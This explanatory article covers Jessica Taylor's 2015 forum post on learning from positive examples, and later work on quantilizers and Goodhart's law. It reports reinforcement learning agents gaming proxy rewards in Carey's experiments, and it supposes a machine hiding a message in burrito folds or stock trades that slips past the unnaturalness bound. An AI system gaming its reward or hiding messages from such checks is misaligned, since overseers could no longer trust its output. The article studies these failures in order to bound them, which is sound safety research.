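# Jessica Taylor's "Learning a concept using only positive examples"

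## The problem: making something new from good examples alone

Concept learning is the task of working out a general category, such as "dog" or "prime number", from particular instances. The usual version in machine learning is classification, in which a program receives examples that belong to the category (positive examples) and examples that do not (negative examples), and finds a rule that separates them. Jessica Taylor's *Learning a concept using only positive examples* (2015) is a short technical post on a harder version, in which the program receives only positive examples. The system Taylor had in mind makes new objects rather than sorting existing ones, and is capable enough to make things nobody has seen before. Taylor wanted it to avoid edge cases, meaning objects that formally fit the learned concept but differ from the examples in ways that matter.

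The post appeared on 28 April 2015 on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a site for mathematical work on AI alignment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, helped build the site, which had opened to the public on 18 March. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) lists articles posted there during several months of private use. In *Welcome, new contributors!*, LaVictoire (2015) described the forum's subject as the difficulty of getting machines to pursue the goals their developers intended rather than a proxy for them, even when the machines are better at solving problems than the developers are. Many of the first users came from a closed email group on decision theory or from the group blog LessWrong. The AI Alignment Forum replaced the site in 2018, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*.

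Taylor had studied computer science at Stanford, according to her LessWrong profile, and had not yet joined MIRI's staff when she published the post. At the end of May 2015, MIRI's incoming director, Nate Soares, announced in *Grants and fundraisers* that she would start as a full-time researcher in August. Bensinger (2015), in *July 2015 Newsletter*, called her a new hire and mentioned her part in a project on learning human preferences from often irrational behavior.

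### The burrito machine

Taylor's running example is a machine that makes burritos with a nanofactory, a hypothetical device that builds objects atom by atom. The machine learns from configuration files, each giving the exact arrangement of atoms in one good burrito. It has to make burritos similar to these examples, but not necessarily exact copies.

A commenter on Taylor's post explained the motivation for this task. Suppose an AI system is superhuman at engineering, and its owners want something simple from it without risking vast unforeseen consequences. They let it scan many human-made burritos and ask it for another. The acceptable burritos form a very narrow and irregular region in the space of all arrangements of atoms. Even among arrangements that are closer to a training burrito than any other training burrito is, most would poison a person, and some contain self-replicating nanobots.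 So physical closeness to a good example, at least when measured atom by atom, is a poor guide to whether a new burrito is acceptable.

The same commenter objected to the apparently easy solution of copying one of the scanned burritos exactly, because an exact copy obviously requires nanotechnology and the owners would rather the system use dull agricultural and culinary robots. The owners can't simply forbid nanotechnology, because they have no examples with which to specify it, and a creative engineer could find very similar things that they would never think of.

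### Why a learned classifier fails under search

A machine could fail to make a good burrito under the obvious design, which is to train a classifier on human judgments of what is and is not a good burrito and then build whatever the classifier rates highest. This could happen even if the classifier were very accurate on the output of every kitchen in the world. Training determines how the classifier treats the variables that made a difference among the examples, but it can ignore variables that never differed, or never affected the judgments, without becoming less accurate.

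A powerful search moves variables that the classifier ignores away from their ordinary values. Suppose the classifier's score rises with the firmness of the tortilla, and some molecule not found in nature makes a tortilla slightly firmer. The score doesn't penalize the molecule, because no example contained it. The highest-scoring burrito will then contain as much of the molecule as it takes to maximize firmness, even if eating it would kill a person. The same happens with any ignored variable that trades off against something the score counts, so the search pushes many of them to extremes at once.

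The standard guarantees of learning theory do not cover this case. Uniform convergence results show that a rule which does well on enough training cases will do about as well on new ones. As *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* points out, these results assume that the new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, or a very similar one. A burrito that a search has selected from all possible arrangements of atoms does not come from such a distribution. The same post considers online learning, which drops this assumption and corrects the learner as it goes along, but still permits errors, and one of them might be in a decision that matters enormously. Active learning, in which the learner chooses which cases to ask a person about, could in principle find the right concept without any mistake along the way, but it depends on finding good questions. If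 each answer rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, twenty answers are enough to pick one out of a million. If no question can eliminate more than one wrong hypothesis, the learner may need 999,999 answers, and the post warns that a hypothesis class made up of computer programs could behave this way.

### Why negative examples do not cure it

Adding counterexamples does not solve the problem if they are also things that people or natural processes can already make. A commenter discussed such a case in December 2015 under another post, *Communicating concepts in value learning*, which had suggested treating concepts as clusters of similar things. In the commenter's example, an AI system sees millions of acceptable burritos, along with millions of bad burritos and of objects that are not burritos, and must then build things more like the first group than the rest. All of these examples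 come from the small part of the machine's possible output that people or nature can already produce, and their labels carry no information about the ways a new object could differ from everything in that part.

Suppose we describe each object with two variables. The first measures how burrito-like the object is, and is 1 for the good burritos and 0 for the counterexamples. The second measures the quantity of nanobots in it, and is 0 in every example. The good burritos are then at (1, 0) and the counterexamples at (0, 0). A new burrito containing a quantity h of nanobots is at (1, h), so its squared distance is h² from the good burritos and 1 + h² from the counterexamples. It is closer to the good burritos however large h is, and adding more counterexamples at (0, 0) would not change this.

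The clustering post's writer replied that the system need not compare raw measurements. If it first learned a compact set of features for describing the world, most combinations of those features might correspond to something close to the real examples. This is a fair answer to the geometric problem, but it depends on the system learning the right features, and the writer doubted that it would in this case. A system that knew nothing of the universe except a million high-resolution scans of burritos might never form a feature for "safe for humans". The writer would have trusted it more if it had also seen people eat burritos.

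Negative examples still help within the slice. Botulinum toxin occurs in nature, so developers can make a burrito that contains it, label it bad and teach the system to leave it out. In a comment on MIRI's later version of the problem, Christiano (2016) quotes the hope behind a more cautious kind of learning, which is that developers should not have to think of every such danger in advance, because good examples that happen to contain no toxin would help teach the system to leave it out.

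### What positive examples can teach

When a learner sees only good examples, none of them ever contradicts a concept that is too broad. Every burrito is also a food, a physical object and an arrangement of atoms. A learner that began by defining a burrito as "any arrangement of atoms" would never meet a positive example that forced it to narrow that concept. Children nonetheless learn from something close to positive examples alone. Murphy (2006), in *Bayesian concept learning*, observes that parents point at dogs and say "dog" but rarely point at other things and say "non-dog".

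The best-known explanation comes from the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. Tenenbaum, in *A Bayesian Framework for Concept Learning*, asked how far, and in what ways, a learner should generalize beyond a few positive examples. The answer turns on how the examples came about. If someone picked them at random from the concept itself, an assumption that goes by the name of strong sampling, then a broad concept makes any particular set of examples less likely than a narrow one does. For a candidate concept h with |h| members, the probability of drawing a given sequence of n examples, with repeats allowed, is

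(1/|h|)ⁿ

provided that all of them belong to h, and zero otherwise. This is the size principle.

Suppose the examples are 3, 5, 13 and 19. They fit both "odd numbers up to 100", which has 50 members, and "primes from 3 to 19", which has 7. The first example alone is 50/7, or about 7, times more likely under the narrower concept. The factor grows to about 51 after two examples, about 364 after three, and (50/7)⁴, or about 2,603, after four. The examples are still consistent with the odd numbers, but it would be a remarkable coincidence for four random odd numbers below 100 all to be primes below 20.

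| Candidate concept | Members | Likelihood of 3, 5, 13, 19, relative to "odd numbers up to 100" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers from 1 to 100 | 100 | 0.06 |
| Odd numbers up to 100 | 50 | 1 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 2,603 |
| Primes from 3 to 19, except 7 | 6 | 4,823 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 24,414 |

The last two rows show why a learner cannot choose a concept by size alone. The principle favors the smallest set that contains the examples, so a machine that followed only this principle would just reproduce its training burritos. Murphy gives the example of the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64, for which "powers of two except 32" has a higher likelihood than "powers of two". A prior rules out the odd exception. It is the weight each concept has before any examples arrive, and it is low for contrived concepts. By Bayes' rule, the learner's final confidence in a concept is proportional to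 its prior multiplied by its likelihood.

The inference also depends heavily on strong sampling. Under weak sampling, where someone picks numbers without regard to the concept and then labels them, every concept that fits the examples has the same likelihood, so more examples of the same kind don't help the learner choose between them. In Murphy's illustration, a learner who starts with equal confidence in "powers of two", "even numbers" and "all numbers below 100" still gives 88 a two-thirds chance of belonging after seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, because two of the three concepts contain it.

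### Two ways to learn a set of good burritos

Applying this method to burritos requires a prior over an enormous range of possible concepts. The theoretical ideal in Taylor's post is Solomonoff induction, which treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data. A program n bits long starts with a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. These starting weights give a distribution over possible data called the universal prior. As data arrive, Solomonoff induction keeps the programs that fit them and predicts with a weighted average of those programs' predictions. No real computer can do this, so Taylor supposes that the machine has a hypercomputer, an imaginary device without the usual limits on computation. This assumption separates what a perfect learner should do from how to approximate one.

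Taylor considered two ways of learning a set of good burritos along these lines, and rejected both. The first is to look for a simple set and assume that each of its members was equally likely to appear as a training example. This applies the size principle to arrangements of atoms instead of numbers. Taylor thought the sampling assumption was much too strong. Kitchens are not equally likely to produce every arrangement of atoms that would make a good burrito. If all the training burritos came from a restaurant that serves no fish, a learner that assumed uniform sampling would treat the absence of fish as strong evidence that burritos do not contain it, even though the absence is explained by the restaurant's menu.

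Uniform draws also create a bias toward physically simple objects. The atoms of a warm, moist burrito can be arranged in vastly more ways than those of a frozen crystal, so a region of crystalline burritos contains few members. Adding a million of them to a set of 10²⁰ enlarges it by one part in 10¹⁴, which hardly lowers the likelihood of the training data, even though nothing in the data resembles them. A related problem came up in the comments, where someone proposed choosing burritos with low information content relative to good recipes. Taylor answered that heat and disorder dominate a burrito's information content, so the proposal would select small, cold, crystalline ones.

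Her second alternative replaces the uniform draws with draws from the universal prior, restricted to the set. The size of a set is then the total prior probability of its members rather than their number. A simple crystalline burrito has a high prior probability, so including it carries a correspondingly larger penalty, which removes the bias toward such burritos. But the account of where the examples came from is no more realistic, because cooks do not draw from the universal prior either. Taylor expected the method to give unreasonable results.

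### Learning a distribution instead

Both alternatives try to find the boundary of a set while assuming how the examples are distributed within it. Taylor's approach learns this distribution instead. A probability distribution assigns each possible object a number between zero and one, with all the numbers adding up to one. The machine uses a variant of Solomonoff induction to learn a distribution b, called the natural distribution, from the training burritos. The probability of a configuration x is b(x). To make a burrito, the machine draws a configuration at random from b and prints it. If b matches the process that produced the training burritos, the result should be about as safe as another burrito from the same kitchens. Taylor acknowledged that the induction would learn the right distribution only "with some caveats".

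Tenenbaum's *Bayesian Modeling of Human Concept Learning* (1998) also considers, and rejects, methods that estimate a probability for each object and accept the object if that probability exceeds a threshold. Positive examples are enough to estimate the probabilities, but the right threshold can differ by many orders of magnitude between concepts, and setting it requires negative examples. This objection is weaker for a machine that only has to make things, because it can draw from b without setting a threshold for what counts as a burrito, though Taylor's measure of unnaturalness later introduces a different kind of limit.

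What it means for such a machine to be safe also needs a definition. Let c be a cost function, which gives each burrito x a harm c(x) of zero or more. The expected cost under b is the average harm, with each burrito weighted by its probability:

E_b[c] = Σ b(x) c(x)

where the sum runs over all possible burritos. If 99 percent of draws do no harm, 0.9 percent do one unit and 0.1 percent do 100 units, the expected cost is 0.009 + 0.1, or 0.109. The rarest outcome accounts for most of it. Nobody has to be able to write c down, and in practice nobody could, since a complete list of the ways in which a burrito can do harm is just what the developers lack.

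Rare outcomes matter here because Solomonoff induction gives every configuration a nonzero probability, so burritos that contain nanobots have a minute probability under b. As long as the machine draws from b itself, they add to the expected cost only in proportion to that probability. They become dangerous when something makes them more likely, for instance when the nanofactory can print only some of the configurations that b gives weight to.

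## The 2015 post: a measure of unnaturalness and a bound on harm

### Restricting the machine to what it can make

A nanofactory may be unable to print some burritos, and its owners may want only high-quality ones or only those that dull kitchen robots could have made. The feasible set F is the set of burritos that the machine is able or allowed to make, and it may contain none of the training burritos.

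The obvious way to respect this limit is to draw from the natural distribution b and throw away every draw that falls outside F. If b(F) is the total natural probability of all the feasible burritos, the machine then makes a burrito x in F with probability

b(x | F) = b(x) / b(F)

and never makes one outside F. Dividing by b(F) makes the remaining probabilities add up to one again.

The division can be disastrous. Suppose F contains only two burritos, both full of nanobots, with natural probabilities of ¾ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and ¼ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Since b(F) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the division raises their probabilities to ¾ and ¼, and the machine is certain to print one of them. The new probabilities don't show how improbable both burritos were originally. A distribution learned by Solomonoff induction contains no zeros, so the problem won't show up as an obvious division by zero.

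### Bits of unnaturalness

The number that disappears in the division is b(F), and Taylor's measure of danger in *Learning a concept using only positive examples* starts from it. The bits of unnaturalness of F are

−log₂ b(F)

A feasible set that contains everything b could produce has 0 bits, and each halving of the set's natural probability adds one bit. A set with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and a one-in-a-million set has about 20. If a set has k bits, the machine needs 2ᵏ draws from b, on average, to get a feasible burrito. When k is small, kitchens had a fair chance of producing a feasible burrito anyway. Taylor thought that even a one-in-a-million burrito was unlikely to be dangerous.

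The machine might do something other than draw from b and discard. It might favor the tastier burritos in F, for example. Taylor therefore extended the measure to any output distribution f, meaning any distribution from which the machine draws what it makes. The danger lies in a burrito that is much more probable under f than under b, so the measure looks for the worst case:

bits of unnaturalness of f = log₂ max f(x)/b(x)

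where the maximum runs over all the burritos that f can produce. The two definitions agree. If f is b restricted to F, then f(x)/b(x) equals 1/b(F) for every feasible burrito, and the logarithm of that is −log₂ b(F). (The post prints a minus sign in front of the second formula too. This must be a slip, because it would make the result negative and break the agreement. The post also uses the letter d for the output distribution and f for the feasible set.)

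A small example with four kinds of burrito shows how the general version works.

| Burrito | Natural probability b(x) | Output probability f(x) | Ratio f(x)/b(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Beef | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Chicken | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish | 1/8 | 1/2 | 4 |

The largest ratio is 4, so this f has 2 bits of unnaturalness. Only the fish burritos determine this result. Making some burritos rarer doesn't itself increase unnaturalness, but it makes others more likely.

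Information theorists call this quantity the Rényi divergence of order infinity. It belongs to a family of measures of how far one distribution is from another, which *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) surveys in detail. The paper shows that when one distribution is another restricted to a set, every member of the family has the same value. The choice of the maximum therefore matters for a machine that reweights burritos within F, but not for one that draws from b and discards burritos outside F. One commenter on Taylor's post suspected that a maximum would be harder to cheat than the better-known KL divergence, which takes an average.

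### A test for distributions

Taylor introduced the proposal as a form of "classification" that uses only positive examples, but it does not produce a classifier in the usual sense, because it assigns a number to a way of making burritos instead of a yes-or-no label to a particular burrito.

Taylor's measure scores a machine by the whole distribution of burritos it produces. Scoring each burrito on its own, with −log₂ b(x), and rejecting those that score too high would be close to the commenter's low-information proposal, which Taylor rejected for favoring crystalline burritos. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose b spreads nearly all its probability over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ warm, ordinary burritos, which differ in the positions of their atoms. Each has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and scores 1,000 bits. Suppose also that b gives a total probability of 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion, to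 frozen crystals that come in only 2¹⁰ arrangements. Each crystal has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ and scores 40 bits, so it counts as far more natural than any warm burrito. Taylor's measure reverses the order, giving almost 0 bits to a machine that draws from all the warm burritos and 30 bits to one that draws from the crystals.

The commenter had also suggested a second version, in which the output distribution, rather than each burrito, has low information content relative to b. The hope was that a machine that can already describe mediocre burritos would need only a short addition to describe fancy ones, but a much longer one to describe nanobots. Taylor found this version more promising and worth exploring, but did not work it out. The developers could write b as a program that makes random choices, and allow only modifications too small to introduce nanobots. This limits the complexity of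 the change, whereas bits of unnaturalness measure how much the change raises any burrito's probability.

### The cost bound

The case for bits of unnaturalness rests on a short proof. Let c be any cost function. If f has k bits of unnaturalness, then f(x) ≤ 2ᵏ b(x) for every burrito x, because no ratio exceeds the largest one. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all burritos gives

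E_f[c] = Σ f(x) c(x) ≤ Σ 2ᵏ b(x) c(x) = 2ᵏ E_b[c]

The expected cost of the machine's burritos is therefore at most 2ᵏ times the expected cost of natural ones. The proof assumes nothing about c except that it is never negative, so the bound holds for every such cost function, including the true one, which nobody can write down.

The bound is tight when the only harmful burritos are those whose probability rises most. If only the fish burritos in the table are harmful, and each does 8 units of harm, the expected harm is 1 under b and 4 under f, the full fourfold increase that 2 bits allow. If only the bean burritos are harmful, the expected harm falls by half. A developer who does not know c cannot tell which case applies, and so cannot guarantee any factor smaller than 2ᵏ.

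Suppose F has a natural probability of 1/8. The machine then has 3 bits of unnaturalness, and its burritos have at most 8 times the expected cost of ordinary ones. If ordinary burritos have an expected cost of 0.109 units, as in the earlier example, the machine's have at most 0.872. If F has a natural probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the factor is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and the bound is too loose to be useful. The developers can find this out before the nanofactory makes anything, because the machine can compute the 100 bits from b and F alone. They can set a limit and program the machine not to print when its unnaturalness exceeds it.

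To choose the limit, they could set c to 1 for a catastrophic burrito and 0 for any other, so that the bound applies to the probability of catastrophe. If b gives catastrophic burritos a total probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, a machine with a 20-bit limit makes one with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

All of this is relative to the machine's learned b, which may differ from what kitchens really do. If b makes some poisonous burrito 1,000 times as likely as it really is, that burrito could cause 1,000 times as much harm as a comparison with real kitchens would allow. This is equivalent to another 10 bits, which the measurement does not include.

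### Harmless novelty

Taylor's first worry was that the measure would rule out too much. Every new way of making burritos produces ones that the old ways were unlikely to produce, and most of these burritos are harmless. A system with a strict limit on unnaturalness might be unable to act, because it would have to make burritos that look almost exactly like natural ones.

Small habits can cause this. If cooks fold half of their burritos to the left and a robot folds all of them to the left, the robot's output has one bit of unnaturalness. If the robot has fifty such habits, and cooks vary independently on each, its output has fifty bits, and the bound allows its burritos to be about 10¹⁵ times as harmful as a cook's. A burrito containing nanobots would get the same score if its natural probability were 2⁻⁵⁰.

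The measure can't separate the two cases because the bound holds for every possible cost function, including one under which that exact combination of folds is fatal. To permit the robot, a developer would need to know that c doesn't depend on the folds. Taylor saw no clear solution, since one would require a way to decide which departures from the natural distribution are safe.

Showing the machine more kinds of burrito helps, but it has a side effect that Taylor credited a forum user called Benja with noticing. Probabilities add up to one, so new kinds of burrito take probability away from the old kinds. A machine that makes only the old kinds then counts as more unnatural, even though the developers added the examples to show that more variation was acceptable. Taylor was not sure this was a real problem, because the effect is small unless there are very many new examples. The unnaturalness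 of a machine that sticks to the old kinds rises by about 0.15 bits if the new kinds make up a tenth of the natural distribution, and by one bit if they make up half. The developers could also raise the limit as they add examples.

### Butterfly effects, and the difference between cost and utility

In a post of 28 September 2015, which LessWrong lists on its page *Quantilization*, Taylor suggested defining the cost of an action as how much worse it is than doing nothing, or zero if it is better. A single burrito might change the course of history, for instance by delaying someone who would otherwise have caused an accident. Such butterfly effects are as likely to be good as bad, so people reasonably ignore them when choosing lunch. They do not cancel in the cost bound, however, because a cost function counts harms and leaves out benefits.

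Suppose every burrito is worth 1 unit to the person who eats it, and the distant consequences of natural burritos are 101 units of benefit for half of them and 101 units of harm for the other half. The average natural burrito is worth 1 unit. Its expected cost is 50, since half of the burritos leave the world 100 units worse off. Now suppose the machine makes only the harmful half. It has one bit of unnaturalness, and its expected cost is 100, double that of natural burritos, as the bound allows. But the average value of a burrito falls from 1 to −100. If the distant consequences were a million times larger, the machine would still have one bit of unnaturalness and only double the expected cost, but the loss of value would be about a million times greater.

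So a bound on cost does not bound utility, which is the total value of an outcome, including its benefits. A commenter made this objection about quantilizers, agents that apply the same bound to actions, and concluded that there is no limit on how much worse a quantilizer can do than an agent acting at random. The commenter still thought the idea was excellent. The guarantee is useful when natural behavior has a low expected cost in absolute terms, and ordinary burritos meet that condition only if their distant consequences are ignored.

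To do this damage deliberately, a machine must be able to predict which burritos will turn out badly. Taylor suggested two remedies that target this ability. One is to limit how far a bounded computation, such as the one that draws from f, can exploit butterfly effects. The other is a "false thermodynamic miracle", which makes an AI system act as if an almost impossible event were certain by giving it a utility function that depends on its actions only in worlds where the event happens. Taylor didn't work out how either would apply to burritos.

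A commenter suggested a way to at least detect the problem. For each possible burrito, the system would compare its predictions of the future with and without that burrito. If the predictions differ greatly for only a few burritos, those burritos have a high impact. If they differ greatly for many, the system can foresee butterfly effects, and the developers know they have a problem. The difficulty was still unsolved in November, when MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced Taylor's paper on quantilizers. It acknowledged that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

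### Repeated draws

Repetition is a problem for burritos too, and Taylor considered it a bigger problem than butterfly effects. Over a series of independent draws, the ratios f(x)/b(x) multiply, so the bits add up. Van Erven and Harremoës prove this additivity for all Rényi divergences. Ten burritos from a machine with 3 bits have 30 bits in total. The expected harm from each burrito is at most 8 times that from a natural one, but the bound for all ten together is a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion.

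The larger figure matters only if burritos can do harm in combination. If the total harm is the sum of what each one does alone, the expected harm from ten of the machine's burritos is at most 8 times that from ten natural ones. Taylor's September post gives an example of why this assumption is risky. Every minute, an AI system buys or sells one share of Google, and its natural distribution makes the two equally likely. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. If the trades encode the source code of a dangerous AI system, that system starts running. Each choice had a natural probability of one half, so on its own it has one bit of unnaturalness and at most doubles the expected harm, but the whole sequence has a million bits.

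The setup is contrived, and Taylor did not think a trader choosing independently each minute would spell out the program. The example only shows that the harm from a series of choices need not equal the sum of the harms from each one. Taylor asked whether some intermediate assumption about cost would allow ordinary repeated choices but still rule out the trader.

A burrito machine that draws independently from one fixed f can still send a message, because someone who sees enough burritos can learn f. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common recipes, and cooks fold each burrito to the left or right with equal probability. The machine also uses the recipes equally often, but it always folds a given recipe the same way. Its unnaturalness is one bit, whichever way it folds each recipe. But the 1,000 folds can encode any 1,000-bit message, and someone would need to collect about 7,500 burritos on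 average to see every recipe and read the whole message.

Taylor's proposed fix is to measure the process that chooses f, as well as f itself. The developers would define a natural distribution over distributions, which assigns a probability to each way of making burritos. They would then compare the machine's way of choosing f with this natural distribution. In the folding example, the natural process might pick one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns at random. A machine that also picks at random would measure 0 bits, while one that always picks the pattern for a particular message would measure 1,000 bits and exceed the developers' limit.

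If the choice of f has m bits of unnaturalness, then the series of burritos has at most m bits relative to a natural series, however long it is. Given f, the draws have the same probabilities in both cases, so they add nothing to the ratio. Observing only the burritos, without f, cannot increase the divergence either, by another theorem in van Erven and Harremoës. The bound on harm therefore covers the whole series, including any message in it. However, the developers have to learn a distribution over distributions. One restaurant's burritos are evidence about a single distribution, so the developers would presumably need examples from many restaurants. Taylor speculated that using such a measure throughout an AI system might give guarantees about the whole system, but had not thought this through.

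### The radioactive burrito

Stuart Armstrong, another contributor to the forum, raised a problem with b itself in *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* (2017). He imagined that a distant gamma-ray burst increases the amount of radioactive carbon-14 in the food chain. All the training burritos come from that period, so the machine learns that burritos have a high level of carbon-14. By the time it has to make its own, the radiation has faded, and no burrito made from ordinary ingredients matches b. Armstrong called the unnaturalness of the feasible set infinite. With Solomonoff induction, it would be finite but very large.

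The developers respond by giving the machine more options. Some training burritos had bits of tin-foil wrapping in the food, so the machine has learned that the amount of metal can vary. It now designs a burrito full of metal nanomachines that filter out ordinary carbon-12 atoms, restoring the expected proportion of carbon-14. The feasible set has become more natural by Taylor's measure because it includes these burritos.

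Taylor objected in a comment that these burritos would be very unnatural, since natural ones contain no nanomachines. Armstrong replied that they were "pretty unnatural, but not ruled out", because the examples varied in their metal content but not in their radioactivity. He conceded that he might have chosen a better example. Which burrito scores worse depends on what b has learned, and a few specks of foil in the examples are weak evidence that a natural burrito could contain intricate machinery.

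Granting Armstrong's assumption, suppose b gives a total probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰ to ordinary burritos with normal radiation and 2⁻¹²⁰ to those with nanomachines. If only the ordinary burritos are available, the feasible set has 200 bits. With both kinds, it has about 120, and a machine drawing from b restricted to this set will almost certainly make a burrito with nanomachines. But both sets exceed a 20-bit limit, so a machine with that limit prints nothing in either case.

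The example shows that the measure is unsafe as a ranking, though it doesn't rule out using the measure as a strict test. If the machine prints nothing, its developers might raise the limit until it produces a burrito. Here it would start printing at 120 bits, and its first burritos would be full of nanomachines. It would be safer to add burritos with normal radiation to the training examples, but the developers would first have to notice what the old examples had in common.

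## Limiting optimization: quantilizers and Goodhart's law, 2015 to 2026

### A goal within the limit

The burrito machine's only goal is to make something natural. In her post of 28 September 2015, Taylor credited the earlier post with the limit on expected cost and added a goal for the system to pursue within that limit. The system is now an agent that chooses actions, and b is a base distribution over those actions, which might weight each one by how likely a person would be to take it.

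A q-quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility, the average value of their outcomes according to a utility function U. It then picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. A 0.01-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 1 percent. For each action a in the top fraction,

f(a) = b(a)/q

and f(a) is zero for the rest. An action that straddles the boundary gets whatever probability is left over. At q = 1 the agent just imitates b, and as q approaches zero it turns into a maximizer, which always takes the highest-ranked action.

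In the terms of the burrito machine example, a quantilizer's top fraction is a feasible set with natural probability q, so the quantilizer has at most log₂(1/q) bits of unnaturalness. This limit is about 3.3 bits at q = 0.1 and 6.6 bits at q = 0.01. The developers set it by choosing q, regardless of what the utility function favors.

Taylor proved that no other agent does better under the same limit. Suppose the developers require that, for every cost function c, the agent's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The cost bound shows that an agent meets this requirement if f(a) ≤ b(a)/q for every action. The converse also holds. If f(a*) were greater than b(a*)/q for some action a*, we could choose a cost function equal to 1/b(a*) for that action and zero for all others. The expected cost would then be 1 under b but f(a*)/b(a*) under f, which is more than 1/q.

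The requirement therefore caps the probability of each action a at b(a)/q. To maximize expected utility under these caps, an agent should raise the best action to its cap, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. This is what a q-quantilizer does. In the earlier table of four burritos, fish and chicken each have a natural probability of 1/8. If they are the two tastiest, a 0.25-quantilizer makes each half the time.

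MIRI presented quantilization as a form of mild optimization that formalizes "satisficing", or settling for an action that is good enough. An obvious objection to satisficing is that building a maximizer would be a very effective way to get a good enough result. A quantilizer has some protection against this. If the base distribution assigns probability 2⁻⁴⁰ to building a maximizer, a 0.01-quantilizer builds one with probability at most 100 times that, or about one in eleven billion.

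Quantilizing is easy for moderate values of q, because the agent can draw many actions from b, rank them and pick one from the top. A commenter on Taylor's post was more interested in values of q so small that the agent would need a real search, and saw no tractable way to do that in general.

### Goodhart's law

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimizes it. In Taylor's example, a paperclip factory's output normally correlates with its usefulness to the owner, but a factory that makes an extremely high number of paperclips is likely to be bad for the owner. In a post of 9 January 2016, which *Quantilization* also lists, Taylor derived a guarantee against this from the same inequality.

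Let V be the true value of an action and U the proxy that the agent can compute. Suppose that U differs from V by at most k on average under the base distribution. This assumption is weak because it allows U to be badly wrong about rare actions. With k = 0.01, U could overrate an action with a base probability of one in a million by 10,000 units, and a maximizer might choose that action.

For a quantilizer, we can treat the overestimate as a cost, setting c to U − V where the proxy is too high and to zero elsewhere. The expected cost under b is then at most k, so under f it is at most k/q, which gives

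E_f[V] ≥ E_f[U] − k/q

With k = 0.01, the possible loss is 0.1 at q = 0.1 and 1 at q = 0.01. Whether a smaller q is worthwhile depends on how much proxy value it adds. Suppose the proxy values of natural actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| q | Average proxy value | Largest possible loss | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
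| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1 | −0.005 |

The best guarantee here is about 0.86, at q ≈ 0.14. Taylor also allowed the agent to do nothing, which has a value of zero and would be safer than quantilizing at q = 0.01. Taylor showed that if an adversary could choose V subject only to the limit on average error, the agent's best strategy would be to quantilize with some q, or to do nothing if even the best q guarantees less than zero. The developers have to know k to find the right q, and they can at least test the proxy's accuracy on ordinary actions.

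### When quantilization helps

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, split an agent's true performance into an explicit reward U and an implicit reward I, which covers everything the designer left out of U. The agent has human demonstrations whose average implicit reward is at least −k. Carey showed that if the designer left out only harms, so that I is never above zero, quantilization has the best guarantee, the same U − k/q as before.

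The result changes if U can also omit benefits. If the omitted benefits are unbounded but the omitted harms are bounded, either pure maximization or pure imitation gives the best guarantee. If both are unbounded, as with butterfly effects, only pure imitation gives any guarantee.

Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that an agent could exploit:

- In Mountain Car, the agent should drive a car out of a valley as fast as possible, but its proxy reward was how far to the right the car was. The data were 901 human-controlled episodes.
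- In Hopper, a one-legged robot should stay up and move forward, but its proxy was how far it leaned forward. There were 3,835 episodes.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, and the true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely. There were 380 episodes.

The quantilizers were neural networks that learned to imitate the top fraction q of episodes, ranked by the proxy. Carey's results cover q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each. Reinforcement learning agents that maximized the proxy gamed it in all three tasks and got less true reward than the quantilizers. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation, but in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse.

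The theory predicts a different pattern. Only Video Pinball satisfies the condition for the guarantee, because its implicit reward is never above zero. Carey pointed out that the networks were trained only on samples from the base distribution and only approximated a true quantilizer. The amount of data may also have mattered, since the top 1 percent is about 38 episodes in Hopper but only 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball.

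### Why a KL penalty is different

Developers of language models commonly use another limit. They train a reward model to predict human ratings of responses, and then train the language model to score highly on it. To keep the language model close to its original version, they subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the two:

KL = Σ f(x) log₂ [f(x)/b(x)]

The KL divergence is the average of the log-ratio under f, whereas unnaturalness is its maximum. The two differ greatly for rare outcomes. Suppose f gives a 1 percent probability to an outcome whose natural probability is one in a billion, and otherwise matches b. The log-ratio for that outcome is about 23 bits, but it has a weight of only 1 percent in the average, so the KL divergence is about 0.2 bits. If that outcome is the only harmful one, the expected harm is ten million times higher under f than under b.

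A limit on KL divergence limits the ratio only very loosely. A lemma in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) bounds the ratio by 1 + √(δ/2)/p for an outcome with natural probability p, where δ is the KL divergence in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For the one-in-a-billion outcome, this bound allows a ratio of about 275 million.

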